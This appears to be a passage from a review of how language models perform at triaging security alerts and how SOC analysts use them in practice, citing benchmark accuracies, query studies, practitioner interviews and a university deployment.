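The test was also easier than it looks. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms. AIDA's instructions may have suited this pattern, because the researchers had adjusted them on 170 other alerts from the same recording. However, AIDA also found 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording, which is somewhat reassuring. The miss rates are also percentages of alerts rather than of attacks.

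General-purpose models did poorly on CrowdStrike's alerts. Khanna and colleagues tested five models, without further training, on 1,000 alerts, and accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.6, recognised 97.2% of the benign alerts but only 47.0% of the malicious ones. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports much better results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on two public collections of network traffic. The difference may come from the evidence, because that test supplied the relevant traffic recording with each alert, while the models tested on CrowdStrike's alerts received a single sensor record. A SOC therefore needs to test the model it plans to use with the evidence that model will have in operation.

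### Language models in working SOCs

The largest field study suggests that analysts mostly use language models for smaller tasks than verdicts. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. According to Ndichu and colleagues, 31% of the queries were about understanding or writing commands, 22% were about writing or editing text, and 41% of the conversations were one-off exchanges. *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, adds that analysts preferred evidence and context that helped them make their own decisions. The analysts all came from one organisation, and the counts don't measure whether the answers were right.

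Thurner and colleagues found similar preferences in interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting and analysing incidents. They worried that people would rely on the models too much and miss attacks. The drone study's chatbot results suggest the same risk. However, one large company used a language model to triage alerts about logins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in time.

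The university study is smaller but followed complete investigations. Six analysts used the assistant on 108 tickets that they chose themselves, and three of them handled 100 of these. The analysts reused at least part of the assistant's draft text in their final reports on 91% of the tickets, but their verdicts matched the assistant's on only 67%. In seven cases the assistant's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". Banstola and colleagues considered one of these a clear error by the assistant and the other six matters of judgment.

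The 67% does not measure accuracy, because the analysts read the draft before deciding and nobody re-examined the tickets independently. Banstola and colleagues take the corrections as a sign that analysts did not trust the assistant blindly. They also note that the assistant had no official approval and analysts used it at their own risk, so analysts may check its work less carefully once their managers approve the assistant.
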